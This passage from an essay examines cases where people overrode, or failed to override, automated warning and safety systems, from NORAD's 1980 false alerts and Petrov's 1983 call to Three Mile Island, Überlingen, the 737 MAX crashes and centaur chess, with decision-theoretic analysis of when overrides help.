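NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them a dummy message. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

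The false numbers first appeared at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD's chronology and a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, which the National Security Archive has published, give roughly this sequence for the night of 3 June:

| Minutes after first display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
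| 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to start their engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference of the command posts |
| 24 | He raises it to a conference of senior officers |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
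| 29 | NORAD formally declares that there is no attack |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the false alerts for the Armed Services Committee and reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The posts reached this conclusion because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. At one point the screens indicated that 220 missiles had already landed.

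The alert still lasted half an hour. The duty officer raised the level of the conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack, but that step automatically triggered further precautions on the checklist, and an aircraft took off as a result. The officers' disbelief prevented anything irreversible.

On 6 June NORAD ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings recurred. SAC's crews started their engines again, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors. NORAD took less than four minutes to declare that there was no attack, and SAC stayed on alert for 17 minutes. In a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), Odom noted that this time the alarm had not reached the level of a senior officers' conference.

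### Petrov and the Oko satellites, 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was commanding the bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, the Soviet early-warning satellites. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, describe this as a tense period, when the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. Earlier that month, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that they took for an American spy plane.

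Oko reported one missile launched from the United States and then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Sunlight had triggered the satellites' infrared sensors. *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2022), the fullest recent reconstruction, reports that Petrov first checked data from other Oko satellites, which agreed with the warning. His staff could not confirm it visually because of bad weather. Experts put the time available for such checks at eight to 15 minutes. Petrov thought the odds of a real attack were about 50/50, and reported a false alarm.

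He had several reasons. He expected a first strike to use far more than five missiles and to come from more than one base. Neither radar nor telescopes had confirmed the launches. He also found the top reliability rating suspicious, because he did not think such a high rating was justified under those conditions. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) explains that he was a software engineer who spent most of his time improving Oko's programs, and that the Soviet Union had put the system into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready.

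The empty radar screen was at first weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. Physics Today points out that ground radar would have picked up real missiles only some minutes after the alarm, so Petrov would have seen an empty screen in the first minutes of a real attack too.

Nearly everything known about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later. He kept no log during the alarm, and his superiors reprimanded him for not keeping one. It is also unclear how far the warning had gone by the time he rejected it. He recalled that the system had already alerted the General Staff automatically because several launches came so close together.

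### The Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had written to neighbouring countries the previous December about the launch, but the operators at the Olenegorsk radar station did not know about it and passed on a warning.

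This is the weakest of the five examples of a person overruling a machine. The equipment correctly detected a rocket. Unal and colleagues attribute the mistake to the operators' interpretation, though elsewhere they say the warning system classified the rocket as a nuclear missile. Russian officials have released little about who rejected the warning, when, or why.

According to many accounts, President Boris Yeltsin received his nuclear briefcase within minutes and activated it, which would have been a first for any Soviet or Russian leader. Experts who spoke to Unal and colleagues in confidence mentioned another version, in which officials staged the activation the next day to show that Russia's forces were ready. On the documents available so far, the case shows that a warning can be wrong even when every instrument works. A letter might have prevented the false alarm if it had reached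 the right people.

### What the doubters relied on

The best evidence came from sensors that worked on a different principle. The American warning system relied on satellites that detect the heat of a rocket engine and radars that track the missile itself, so a single fault or natural effect was unlikely to cause false readings in both. In June 1980 a duty officer could compare the numbers from NORAD with those arriving directly from some of the sensors. Agreement among Petrov's satellites could not settle the question, because sunlight could cause the same false reading in several of them.

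This kind of doubt is a sound reason for an override and needs no special insight. The Air Force soon made it part of the procedure. SAC's duty officer originally had instructions to alert the bomber crews at any indication of attack. After June 1980, under most conditions, he had to compare the two sets of data first.

Judging an attack by whether it makes military sense is less dependable. Five missiles seemed to Petrov too few for a real attack. But in 1995 the Russians considered whether a single missile might be meant to blind their radars with an electromagnetic pulse before the main attack. The 1979 simulation would have passed any such test because its designers had made it resemble a real attack.

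The political situation can also mislead people judging a warning. Khrushchev's visit to New York was a good reason to doubt the Thule radar, and friendly relations made an American attack in 1995 unlikely. In 1983 the political situation made an attack more believable, but Petrov still doubted the warning. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the American false alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with a crisis or Soviet missile tests.

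### Did a person prevent a war?

None of these systems could launch a missile by itself. Hart and Goldwater found that only trained people could order action in response to a warning, and concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. The Americans never held the final type of conference, which brings in the president. Perimeter, a Soviet system of the 1980s designed to retaliate after the country's leaders had died, still required a few officers in a bunker to take the last step.

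Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has made the strongest case against the claim that Petrov saved the world. He has no doubt that Petrov made the right call and deserves credit. But the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate, and was only beginning to prepare to launch during one. Under either plan, Podvig argues, it would have waited for nuclear explosions on its own territory before launching. A warning from Petrov's unit also had to pass through three more command centres before a decision, those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. On the satellites' evidence, the General Staff and the political leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command that prepared the forces to retaliate.

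Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought the danger was greater. He believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had heard that an attack was under way and had only a couple of minutes to decide. Peacetime plans don't prove what frightened leaders would do, and Soviet leaders in 1983 were seriously worried about a surprise attack. If the alarm had already reached the General Staff, Petrov's message was also the first informed reason anyone there had to doubt it.

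The chance that a false warning would have been caught above Petrov depends on whether the three higher command centres would have judged it independently. Suppose each had an 80% chance of spotting the error. If their judgments were independent, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three simply relied on Petrov's report, the chance would be closer to 20%. Podvig is surely right that Petrov was not the last safeguard, but the others would have been weaker if the officer who knew the satellites best had confirmed the attack.

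American accounts also differ. Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible step. The GAO told Congress in 1985 that the false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements can be true, because moving bombers and command aircraft can be premature without being irreversible. But Blair thought the safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when American planners added an option to launch missiles while an attack was still on its way.

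On the available evidence, people stopped several false warnings from going further, and Petrov probably shortened a dangerous episode. Nobody has shown that the Soviet Union would have launched missiles if he had confirmed the attack.

### Why there is no success rate

In the fourfold table, the row for cases where the system was right is empty because no attack took place. Every rejected warning was therefore a correct rejection. An officer who dismissed every alarm without checking it would have had the same perfect record as Petrov. These cases can't show whether warning officers could tell real attacks from false alarms.

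The famous cases are also a tiny share of all alarms. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences that American command posts held to assess warning data:

| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine check of sensor data | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Senior officers assess a threat | 2 | 2 |
| President joins | 0 | 0 |

These figures leave out some alarms. NORAD estimated that computers or communications equipment sent false information two or three times a year, but nobody recorded these incidents before June 1980. On 28 May 1980, thousands of missiles appeared on the screens of two command posts for a few seconds, and the officers on duty did not call a conference.

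Secrecy hid other cases for years. On 3 October 1979, a coastal radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Colonel Odom received a call at four in the morning and wondered what to do with the four or five minutes left. Hart and Goldwater gave the incident one sentence. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* made his account available in 2022. The Soviet Union disclosed nothing about Petrov's alarm until the 1990s, and may have had other serious false alarms that are still unknown to outsiders.

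A long run without disaster does not prove that the risk was low. American officers assessed 147 possible threats in those 18 months, and none led to war. By a standard statistical rule, no failures in 147 trials is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2% (3 / 147). At 78 possible threats a year, a 2% rate would mean more than one accidental war a year. Decades without such a war show that the true rate was much lower, but not how low. If one of these alarms had caused a nuclear war, there might be no records or historians, so anyone able to study the question will find that every alarm ended safely, whether the danger was small or large.

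### Better systems and less doubt

Petrov doubted Oko's warning partly because he knew the system's faults. An officer who had seen it work perfectly for 20 years would have had less reason to doubt the same report of five missiles.

Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in 100,000, and the system would always detect it. How far an officer should believe an alarm then depends on how often the system raises false ones:

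| One serious false alarm every | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1,000 days | about 1% |
| 100,000 days | 50% |
| 10 million days | about 99% |

In the last row, believing the alarm is reasonable, but an officer who does so will also believe the rare false alarm. Better technology still helps if false alarms become rarer faster than people become more willing to believe them. But if false alarms fall to a hundredth of their former number and officers believe all of them instead of 1%, they will act on as many false alarms as before.

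A system's stated confidence is a poor substitute for a track record. The Thule radar was brand new when it reported 99.9% certainty, so no one could check that figure against past alarms. Petrov saw Oko's top rating as a reason for suspicion because he knew how the software worked. Someone without that knowledge would more likely have trusted the rating.

Knowing that a system is unreliable helps only if people are free to act on it. On 6 June 1980 SAC knew about the fault but still started its engines, because its rules called for precautions even when the data were ambiguous. Frequent false alarms can also make people careless. After the November 1979 alarm, Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that he was disturbed by the "complacency" with which officials handled them.

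### The break-even ratio for a warning officer

For a warning officer, *p* is the chance that the alarm is false, *H* is the harm of acting on a false alarm, and *C* is the harm of rejecting a true one. Petrov put the odds at 50/50, which makes the break-even ratio of *H* to *C* equal to 1, so rejecting the alarm was right if a mistaken response would have been worse than a missed warning. For an officer who is 99% sure that the attack is real, the break-even ratio is 99, so rejecting the alarm is right only if a mistaken response would be more than 99 times as bad as a missed warning.

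*C* is what the country loses by responding late to a true warning, which might include bombers on the ground, missiles in their silos, or leaders who could have given orders. It excludes the destruction from the attack itself, because the missiles will land whether or not the officer believes the warning. A country whose forces can survive an attack and retaliate afterwards loses less by waiting, so its officers can be more skeptical of warnings. If acting on a false alarm means launching missiles, *H* is a nuclear war that would otherwise not have happened. That could be more than 99 times as bad as a late response, in which case rejecting the alarm is right even for an officer who is 99% sure it is real.

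Odom made a similar argument in an autumn 1979 memo published by the National Security Archive (2019). He opposed launching missiles on electronic warning because the systems were "just not good enough" to show that an attack was under way. He added that a quick launch would gain little because the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos.

The calculation is different for precautions. Suppose that losing the bombers on the ground is 1,000 times as bad as starting their engines needlessly. Leaving the engines off makes sense only if the alarm is more than 99.9% likely to be false. SAC's habit of starting them on ambiguous data was reasonable by this standard, at least on 3 June. But precautions may do more harm than wasting fuel and disrupting sleep. After the June alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, and a defence official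 could not promise that they would not.

An officer can also wait for more evidence. A few minutes would have let Soviet ground radar confirm or contradict Oko. For the Americans, waiting could be dangerous, since missiles from nearby submarines might quickly destroy many of the sensors and command posts. Hart and Goldwater praised the controllers but worried about this danger. They asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that began while they were still looking for the fault behind earlier stray data.

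## Operators and automatic safety systems, 1979–2019

Nobody can know how the nuclear alarms would have ended if the officers had believed them. Accidents in reactors and aircraft are easier to judge, because recorders preserve what the automatic system did, what the operators did and what was happening to the machine. Investigators can usually establish whether the operators or the automatic system was right, and sometimes what would have happened if the operators had made the opposite decision.

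### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed to release excess pressure, then stuck open. Cooling water began escaping from the reactor. Two minutes into the accident, the pressure dropped sharply and two emergency pumps started automatically, adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators cut the flow to less than 100. For long periods that day, the pumps ran too slowly or not at all. The water sank below the top of the fuel, and the metal casing of about 90% of the fuel rods failed.

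The findings in the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* leave little doubt that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the flow.

They reduced it, overruling a correct automatic action, partly because they had been trained to keep the water in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, at a set level. A system completely full of water has no cushion of steam to absorb a surge. The stuck valve was at the top of this tank. Water surged up towards the opening, so the level rose while the reactor as a whole was losing water, and the operators concluded that the reactor had too much. They also reduced it because they believed the valve had closed. A light on the control panel seemed to confirm this, but it showed only that the control system had sent the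 valve a signal to close.

Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in September 1977. They escaped serious consequences because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, warned in a memo that the same events at full power could well have exposed and damaged the fuel. Neither the company nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told other plants what their operators should do.

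Other investigators called operator error the fundamental cause of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the event would have stayed minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it thought operator error was too shallow an explanation, because so much about the plant had confused the operators.

### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, during a gun battle with Iranian patrol boats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers and missile launchers, had tracked the airliner correctly. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found from the system's tapes that the aircraft had climbed steadily to 13,500 feet and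 transmitted only a civilian identification code. But the crew told their captain, Will Rogers, that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

The mistaken identity probably began with one operator's equipment. He selected the aircraft on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by airliners and the Iranian air force. The device that read identification signals did not follow the aircraft automatically, so for almost 90 seconds it stayed pointed at the area around the airport, where it may have picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground. Shortly before Rogers fired, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending. Investigators suggested he might have read out its shrinking distance as its altitude. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed these reports on without checking the console in front of him.

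Experience also misled the crew. In the previous month, American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners.

This is an override only in a loose sense, because the crew didn't realise they were acting against Aegis's data. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify types of aircraft, so the crew had no "airliner" identification to reject.

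Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. Crowe doubted that the altitude reports determined the decision to fire, since the aircraft had not answered warnings, was heading straight for the ship and could still have attacked from 13,000 feet. General George Crist, whose command covered the Gulf, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame*, at least one other American ship nearby had the same information and interpreted it correctly. That supports Fogarty's view, although the ship usually credited with this, USS Sides, was 18 miles away and not in the gun battle.

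### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two equipped aircraft come dangerously close, their units exchange signals and instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Russian Tupolev and a Boeing cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone while a colleague rested, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Within seconds the automatic collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. In the transcript published by the German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, one of the Tupolev's crew says "It says 'climb'" and another replies "He is guiding us down". Both aircraft kept descending. According to the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), they collided at 34,890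 feet, 36 seconds after the Boeing received its first instruction to descend. All 71 people aboard died.

If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would almost certainly have passed each other safely. The controller's order would probably have worked too if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time they collided. They collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

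The Tupolev's crew had some reason to trust the controller. According to the aviation journalist David Learmount, he repeated his order seven seconds after the first TCAS instruction to climb. He also said that the conflicting traffic was on their right, when the Boeing was on their left. RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* argues that this may have made them think there was a third aircraft that TCAS was not showing. The controller did not know what TCAS had instructed the crew to do.

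The BFU found that the rules on whether a crew should follow TCAS or the controller were incomplete and partly contradictory, even though two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided in January 2001 after one crew obeyed a controller against TCAS. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, now gives TCAS precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. A pilot who overrides TCAS for a good reason that the other crew doesn't know about still disrupts that crew's response, so the case for a fixed rule is much stronger here than for a system that advises one person.

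### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft after accepting missile classifications that they should have rejected. On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet returning from a mission as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen. On 2 April, the system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles shot it down, killing the pilot.

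The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew's training had focused on recognising general types of threat and had not prepared them to identify false alarms. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot ran largely automatically and that the Army had taught operators to trust the software.

Trusting the system made sense against ballistic missiles, the threat it was designed for, because an operator who hesitates over a real one may lose the only chance to intercept it. Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles in the same war. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, many within view of Patriot radars, so even a very low misclassification rate could produce several false targets.

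### Qantas 72, 7 October 2008

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia with 315 people aboard when one of its three air-data units began sending false readings. The flight-control computers compared the three units, and if one reading differed sharply from the others they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. The software could not handle false spikes 1.2 seconds apart, and when these arrived the computers pushed the nose down. The dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. *In-flight upset* (2011), the report by Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB, records at least 119 injuries, 12 of them serious.

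The captain, Kevin Sullivan, pulled back on his control stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond until the computers' command ended about two seconds later. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes after the first. Sullivan flew by hand from then on and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

The ATSB praised Sullivan but credited him with less than the common claim that he saved everyone on board. His quick response helped limit the first descent to 690 feet, and a clumsier pull on the stick could have thrown people around more violently. But each faulty command ended before the computers could respond to his inputs, and the investigators considered it very unlikely that the software flaw could have led to anything worse.

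An override could have prevented the injuries if the crew had switched off the faulty unit in the two minutes before the first dive. The ATSB did not think it reasonable to expect this. No message told the crew to do it, and they had no reason to suspect that the fault could affect the flight controls. Two other Qantas flights had the same fault:

| Flight | What pointed to the faulty unit | When the crew switched it off |
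|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2006 | An intermittent fault light | After 30 minutes |
| 7 October 2008 | No light or procedure before the dives | Not before either dive |
| 27 December 2008 | A new procedure from Airbus | After 28 seconds |

According to the ATSB, Airbus had issued the procedure on 15 October 2008, eight days after the accident. Engineers had already analysed the software, so the December crew only had to recognise the symptoms.

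### Two Lion Air flights, 28 and 29 October 2018

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing had not told pilots about the software. In Denpasar, Bali, Indonesia, engineers fitted one Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement sensor that was also faulty.

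On the aircraft's next flight, to Jakarta on 28 October 2018, a stall warning began shaking the captain's control column just after take-off. The crew compared their instruments, decided that the captain's display was unreliable and let the copilot fly. According to Aviation Safety Network, the nose then moved down automatically three times, and the crew set the tail's trim switches to "cut out". This disconnected the motor that MCAS used. The captain later reconnected the motor, but the problem returned and he disconnected it again. The crew adjusted the tail with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

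The captain logged the faulty speed and altitude readings but not the use of the cut-out switches. Engineers in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure tubes, which did not fix the sensor, and returned the aircraft to service.

The next morning a different crew took off as Lion Air Flight 610 and met the same fault. According to AviationNews.eu's account of the preliminary report, they trimmed the nose back up after each nose-down movement and kept control for about ten minutes. They apparently never used the cut-out switches. The captain eventually gave control to the copilot, who corrected the trim less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

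Roger Cox, a retired American accident investigator, asked in Fortune (2018) why one crew had coped and the next had not. Both had the same switches. The first crew recognised the movements as a runaway trim motor, for which a standard checklist existed. News reports later credited a third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit, with a large part in the diagnosis. He was not flying and could watch the trim wheel. The second crew had only two people to fly the aircraft, work through checklists for the false speed readings and deal with the trim.

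The Indonesian investigators found deficiencies in the second crew's communication and manual flying, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, also lists the undisclosed software and its reliance on one sensor among the causes. The previous day's landing shows that a crew could survive this failure, but it is weak evidence that an average crew would.

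The first crew's success might have remained unknown if the aircraft had not crashed the next day. The only record of a successful override is often a repair request, and this one omitted the important part.

### How long people had

The time available ranged from more than two hours to 36 seconds:

| Event | Time available |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | More than two hours before anyone stopped the leak |
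| Lion Air 610 | About ten minutes of repeated trim movements |
| USS Vincennes | About 3 minutes 40 seconds from the captain's first awareness of the aircraft to his decision |
| Qantas 72 | Two minutes from the first false reading to the first dive |
| Patriot and the Tornado | About one minute |
| Überlingen | 36 seconds from the first TCAS instruction to climb or descend to the collision |

More time did not reliably produce better decisions. The operators at Three Mile Island had the most time and still misunderstood the reactor, because they interpreted each new sign according to their first explanation. A shift supervisor who had just arrived finally had the leaking line closed. Like the third pilot on the Lion Air flight, he had not already committed to a diagnosis. Similarly, Navy medical experts thought that the petty officer on the Vincennes, under extreme pressure, had unconsciously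 distorted what he saw to fit his belief that an F-14 was attacking.

When there is very little time to act, it is better to have chosen the response in advance. Germany's reactor standards, for example, require automatic systems to control a design-basis accident (one that engineers planned for) for the first 30 minutes without operator action. The Qantas crew in December 2008 also used a response chosen in advance, a short procedure they could carry out without understanding the fault.

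When a person has no time to act, the only option left is to let the machine override them. Since 2014 the US Air Force has equipped F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. When a crash is about a second and a half from becoming unavoidable, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. In May 2016 a trainee over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but the system pulled the aircraft out.

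By the early 2020s the Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots. These claims are more convincing than most counterfactuals, since an unconscious pilot in a dive has few other ways to survive. The tally leaves out needless interventions, which would be the drawback of such a system. To limit them, the designers ranked preventing a crash below avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way. The system therefore waits until nearly any alert pilot would already have pulled up, and the pilot can interrupt it.

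### What people could see

At Three Mile Island more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged alarms fell more than an hour behind. On the Vincennes the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude. He would have had to look at a smaller readout to learn that the aircraft was climbing, and by his own account he preferred to leave those readouts to better-trained operators. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screens.

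The crew of Qantas 72 faced a similar flood of warnings, most of them false. The ATSB thought the worst problem was the lack of a message identifying the faulty unit, and considered better fault detection more valuable than a redesigned display. The false warnings also made the crew trust working equipment less. Sullivan briefly used the second autopilot and then left it off, although the fault would have affected it only during the dives. This added to his workload, though the investigators found his caution understandable.

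People do not always follow a clear instruction. TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew in plain words to climb, and eight seconds before the collision it instructed them to climb faster. The crew could hear these instructions but had no agreed rule about when to trust them over a controller's.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people so often meet these situations unprepared. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. The operator's job is then to watch the machine and take over when it fails, which tends to happen when conditions are abnormal and the work is hardest.

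That job also deprives operators of the practice they need to do it well. Manual skill fades without use, and so does the understanding of a process that people gain by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted that the first operators of automated plants had learned by running plants manually, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. Watching doesn't replace this practice, because people find it very hard to stay attentive for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Someone who has only been watching also needs time to work out the state of the system before acting, and in an emergency there may not be enough.

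Her argument implies that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at taking over. Simulators help with known faults, but nobody can write an exercise for an unimagined failure. The A330 design flaw behind the Qantas dives had caused such a dive only once in 28 million flight hours.

Air France Flight 447 is the clearest example among airline accidents. In June 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One copilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recovered from the stall. All 228 people aboard died. French investigators found that the copilots had received no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude. Sullivan, by contrast, had been a US Navy fighter pilot before he joined Qantas, and the ATSB judged his handling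 of both dives well measured. Both flights fit the theory, as do later signs that doctors lose skill when they work with AI, but two flights with different faults can't prove that practice made the difference.

Bainbridge also raised a problem that practice cannot solve. If designers use a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, or weigh them faster, the operator cannot check its decisions by repeating the reasoning, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. The Patriot crews were in roughly this position. They could see how the system had classified the Tornado, but they had about a minute to question the classification and little outside information to help them.

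### Ways to disconnect

A person who correctly distrusts a system still needs a way to stop it without losing something essential. On the Lion Air flight of 28 October, the pilots had two switches within reach that cut off the faulty function and left the rest of the aircraft working.

The same switches did not save the next 737 MAX to suffer this failure. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew, who knew about MCAS because of the Lion Air crash, used them within minutes of take-off. But the switches also disconnected the electric trim that pilots operate with their thumbs, leaving only the hand wheel. The aircraft was flying so fast that the force of air on the tail made the wheel almost impossible to turn. The crew apparently switched the electric trim back on to raise the nose, MCAS pushed it down again, and 157 people died. Regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX, after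 two crashes that had killed 346 people.

Three Mile Island showed that making a safety system easy to disconnect is also dangerous. The operators could reduce the emergency cooling whenever they thought it wise, and they did so when the reactor needed it. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required operators to leave the emergency cooling pumps running until certain conditions held, such as the cooling water being at least 50°F below its boiling point. Operators could still overrule the system, but they had to base the decision on measurements that would have revealed the 1979 mistake.

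Boeing combined several of these remedies when it redesigned MCAS. The revised software compares two sensors and does not act if they disagree. It moves the tail only once each time it detects that the nose is dangerously high, and it limits the movement so that pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the control column.

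## Chess teams of humans and engines, 1998–2026

In online chess tournaments from 2005 onwards, a player could either overrule a chess program, known as an engine, or leave it to play alone. The two kinds of entry played each other, which came close to a direct test of whether human overrides help. Nobody runs such a test with two identical reactors, letting operators intervene in only one. Players call a team of a human and one or more engines a centaur when the human chooses the move.

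Overrides are easier to judge in chess than in most fields. Every game has a result, and a bad move does the same harm whether the engine or the human suggested it, so the break-even ratio is about 1. But many positions offer several equally good moves, so a human can often reject the engine's choice without improving or worsening the position.

### From León to the freestyle tournaments

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he introduced Advanced Chess in León, Spain, with a match in which he and Veselin Topalov each consulted an engine during play. Kasparov had previously beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, but this match ended 3–3. *Chess AI Implications Other Fields* attributes the change to the engines cancelling out Kasparov's superiority in tactics. That is plausible, though six games are too few to prove it.

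Freestyle chess went further and allowed any kind of help, including several computers and several people. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* covers the largest events, eight tournaments that the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored between 2005 and 2008. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first tournament using three computers, beating a grandmaster who also had computer help.

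Their ratings were 1685 and 1398. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. Without computers, a player rated 1685 could expect about one point in 100 games against a grandmaster rated 2500. Kasparov later wrote that the amateurs had won because they were so good at directing their computers, which mattered more than chess knowledge or raw computing power.

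One upset is weak evidence for that, but a later study is consistent with it. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch compared players' results in ordinary tournaments with their results as centaurs and found no correspondence. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) describe this study in *Modeling the Centaur* and report that centaurs consistently won the eight PAL tournaments, even though engines were already stronger than any human. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who directed later freestyle events, writes in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) that the results favoured centaurs, but that engines playing alone had some spectacular successes and drew many games.

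### What the human contributed

According to Nickel, human players helped by comparing engines that disagreed, steering the game towards promising positions, and deciding which moves should get more computing time. They seldom tried to out-calculate the engine.

Engines recommended different moves because their programmers had built them differently. In 2014 players commonly used Stockfish for its depth of calculation, Houdini for its balanced evaluation of positions and Komodo for its handling of endgames. When two engines differed, the human could analyze both moves further or trust the engine that usually did better in that type of position. The human was using private information, because neither engine had access to the other's conclusion or its record of reliability.

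Centaurs began steering the game in the opening, where engines play their first moves from a prepared list called an opening book. A centaur who knew an opponent's engine could aim for positions that it tended to misjudge. These were typically closed positions, where pawns block each other, and fortresses, where the weaker side sets up a defence that cannot be broken down. An engine may evaluate its position against a fortress as winning because it has more pieces, while a human can see that no progress is possible.

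A game from the 2014 tournament shows why computing time mattered. Erdogan Günes, a centaur playing Black, could have won with a queen check. Several engines rated the check a draw, and after three and a half minutes he chose another move, which led to a draw. When Nickel's team tested the position on a four-core computer, Stockfish took about three minutes to rank the check first, Komodo about seven and Houdini 80 minutes. But when the team entered the check and the three obvious moves after it by hand, Stockfish found the winning continuation, a rook sacrifice, in about half a minute.

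To find the sacrifice, Günes only had to suspect that the check was worth a closer look and move the engine a few steps down that line. Nickel thinks he trusted the engines too much, so this was a useful override that a centaur failed to make.

### How big the advantage was in 2014

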